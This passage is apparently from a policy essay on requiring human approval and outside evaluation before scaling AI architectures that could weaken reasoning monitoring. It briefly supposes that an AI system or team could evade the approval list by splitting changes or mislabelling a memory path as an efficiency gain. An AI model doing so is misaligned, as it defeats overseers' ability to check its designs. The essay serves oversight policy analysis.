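A company could require human approval for changes that are likely to weaken its monitoring. Such changes might include replacing attention with a recurrent state, adding computation between written tokens, or adding a path that carries information between positions. Faster routines that produce the same outputs could go ahead without this approval. The closest published proposal comes from Korbak and colleagues, who advise developers to consider whether to proceed with designs that lack readable reasoning.

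If reviewers saw only designs about to be scaled up, their workload would be modest. For ASI-Arch, they would have reviewed five designs instead of 1,773. They would need interpretability results as well as benchmark scores to make an informed decision.

An AI system or a hurried team could get around the list by splitting a large change into several small ones, or by describing a new memory path as an efficiency improvement. Work could also move to designs that the list doesn't cover. OpenAI saw a similar shift after it restricted work on Astra in August 2026. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI says people decide what to scale, but it doesn't describe a list of architecture changes that need special approval, and no law or standard seems to require one.

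Outside evaluators could check whether a company's description of its architecture is accurate and whether its monitoring still works. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access. There is some precedent for detailed access, since METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed the report.

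The main drawback of disclosure is that it may reveal commercial secrets, and architecture is among the most valuable. When METR studied Anthropic's progress, Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the public report. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Developers could limit this risk by giving evaluators the full architecture and publishing only the evaluators' conclusions, but the public would have to trust the evaluators' judgement.

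A company could also comply superficially by supplying a diagram without letting evaluators test the model, or by disclosing the design only after the large training run. Evaluators would therefore need access to the model's activations and enough time to object before the run begins.

Anthropic's commitment is voluntary. OpenAI argues that companies should have to track publicly how close they are to self-improving AI systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has called for mandatory safety rules. Such a tracking rule could reveal how much research AI systems do without revealing which architectures they choose. No law or standard seems to require developers to show a new architecture to outside evaluators before scaling it up.
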